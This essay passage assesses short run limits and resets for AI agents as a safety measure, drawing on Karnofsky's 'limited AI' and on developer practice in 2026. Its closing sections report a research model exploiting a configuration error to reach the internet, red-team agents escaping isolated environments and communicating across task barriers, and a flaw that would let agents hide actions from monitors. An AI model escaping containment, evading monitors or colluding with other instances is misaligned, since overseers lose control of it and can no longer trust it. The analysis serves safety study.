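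The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. OpenAI's internal figures partly support him. TechRadar reports that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

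An agent four times as fast as a person would need 30 to 60 minutes for the two-to-four-hour tasks. A one-hour limit would therefore give up much less than the 31-hour figure suggests, though the operator would have to split the longer tasks or allow exceptions. But both success rates had at least doubled since March, so a limit would give up more and more on real work too.

### Is written memory enough?

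An operator can let instances keep notes to recover some of what short runs lose. The writer HunterJay argues that such limited, readable memory could be enough for AI to do most office jobs. This seems plausible for knowledge such as which manager approves a purchase or how a client likes a report laid out. An instance can read a page of these facts quickly, and a supervisor can correct it.

Steven Byrnes thinks the hardest research may require an AI to learn by updating its weights, because notes may leave out too much. If he is right, the AI would need to keep changing as it worked, with no fixed limit on how far it could move from the model its developer had tested.

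The restriction mainly adds handover time to most jobs, if HunterJay is right. If Byrnes is right about the hardest problems, it could rule out some of the work in mathematics and medicine that people most want from AI, and perhaps some of the safety research that short-lived instances are supposed to do.

A developer could compromise by letting a model learn without limits inside the company, testing fixed copies of it at intervals and releasing only those. Customers would get a tested model, but the developer's staff would still work with the riskier one. If freely available models that learned without limits became much better at ordinary jobs, developers would have a reason to release theirs too.

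### Limits for a critical period

Supporters can argue for short runs without claiming that such runs will always be good enough. Karnofsky makes a more modest case for what he calls "limited AI". In Cold Takes, he lists several possible limits besides a short goal horizon. For instance, a developer could keep a system ignorant of human psychology, or train it to write the code a particular person would write instead of the code that best achieves a goal.

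Limited systems could work in teams. One might consider hundreds of possibilities for each line of code, another could learn to make the same choices faster, and others could divide up tasks and summarise results. Karnofsky guesses that such teams "might get us pretty far", although he expects unrestricted systems to be more powerful eventually. Combining limits may also work better than relying on one. An instance with little information outside its task and no goals beyond today is less able to conspire with other instances and has less reason to do so.

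In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company called Magma that could, within a year, build AI powerful enough to transform the world. Magma has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to do the same. It may cause a catastrophe itself if it uses the AI carelessly, but if it does nothing, a less careful company may cause one.

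During this period, Magma could use limited systems to do safety research and find security holes. The systems could also help produce evidence of the danger, to persuade other companies and governments to slow down. Each success might give Magma more time to achieve the next. The limits would have to hold only until Magma could safely build an unrestricted system.

Time spent on handovers matters more when there is little time available. Suppose the safety research would take unrestricted agents twelve months, and each step depends on the last, so extra machines can't speed it up. With ten-minute handovers, hour-long runs would extend it to fourteen months and ten-minute runs to twenty-four, which is the longest lead Karnofsky considers.

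Competition could lead developers to drop the limits before the research is finished. Karnofsky says that Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, would have to be at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others might deploy, and that the level required is likely to keep changing. Limited systems could also speed up the race, because a team of them that can do safety research can probably also help build more capable AI.

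The period may also be getting shorter. In late 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that abilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. If competitors sped up by the same amount, a lead that used to last a year would last about six months. Safety research might speed up too, but less so for a developer that restricted its agents. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress.

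Money alone probably wouldn't make developers give up the limits. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. Handovers would add 17% to that, or about $400 a day, which is less than half of the increase. OpenAI presumably got more work for the extra money, though, while handovers produce no extra work. A developer would find it much harder to accept a limit that stopped its agents from doing something a competitor's agents could do.

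Companies could make the restriction easier to keep by agreeing on limits together, but they would need a way to check each other's compliance. A timer leaves a record of when each run ended, which an outside auditor could inspect. The auditor would also have to look for notes and messages that let the work continue after a run ended. Karnofsky thinks a lot depends on how cautious the world turns out to be, and that this is very hard to predict.

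### What developers did in 2026

No laboratory seems to have publicly announced that it limits run length, or routinely resets its agents, as a safety measure. Laboratories may do so privately, but their products increasingly support long-lived agents. OpenAI's *Agents API* offers "durable cloud agents", and Cloudflare shows why keeping agents available for months is cheap. If a customer has 10,000 agents and each is active 1% of the time, only about a hundred run at any moment.

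Developers have mostly restricted what agents can reach and monitored what they do. OpenAI says it runs persistent agents similar to OpenClaw internally in isolated environments, with automatic review of actions and a separate identity for each agent. In July, it described the whole-run monitor and other safeguards it had added to its long-running model, but mentioned no time limit. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt users less often. It says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but the change shows that developers face pressure to reduce interruptions even from a monitor that doesn't limit run length.

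OpenAI has accepted more burdensome restrictions for short periods. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned training runs were still on hold. The company said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

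In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training and internal use of these models on 1 October. It barred internet access first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments.

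Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. The agents escaped from isolated environments and found ways to communicate across the barriers between tasks. Splitting work among isolated instances relies on the same kind of barrier. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

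These pauses are some evidence that a leading developer will give up speed for safety, at least after an accident. But the September pause lasted 11 days, while Karnofsky's critical period could last two years. OpenAI could also end the pause once engineers had repaired particular faults. No such repair would show that a limit on run length was safe to lift, and developers would give up more work with each more capable model.
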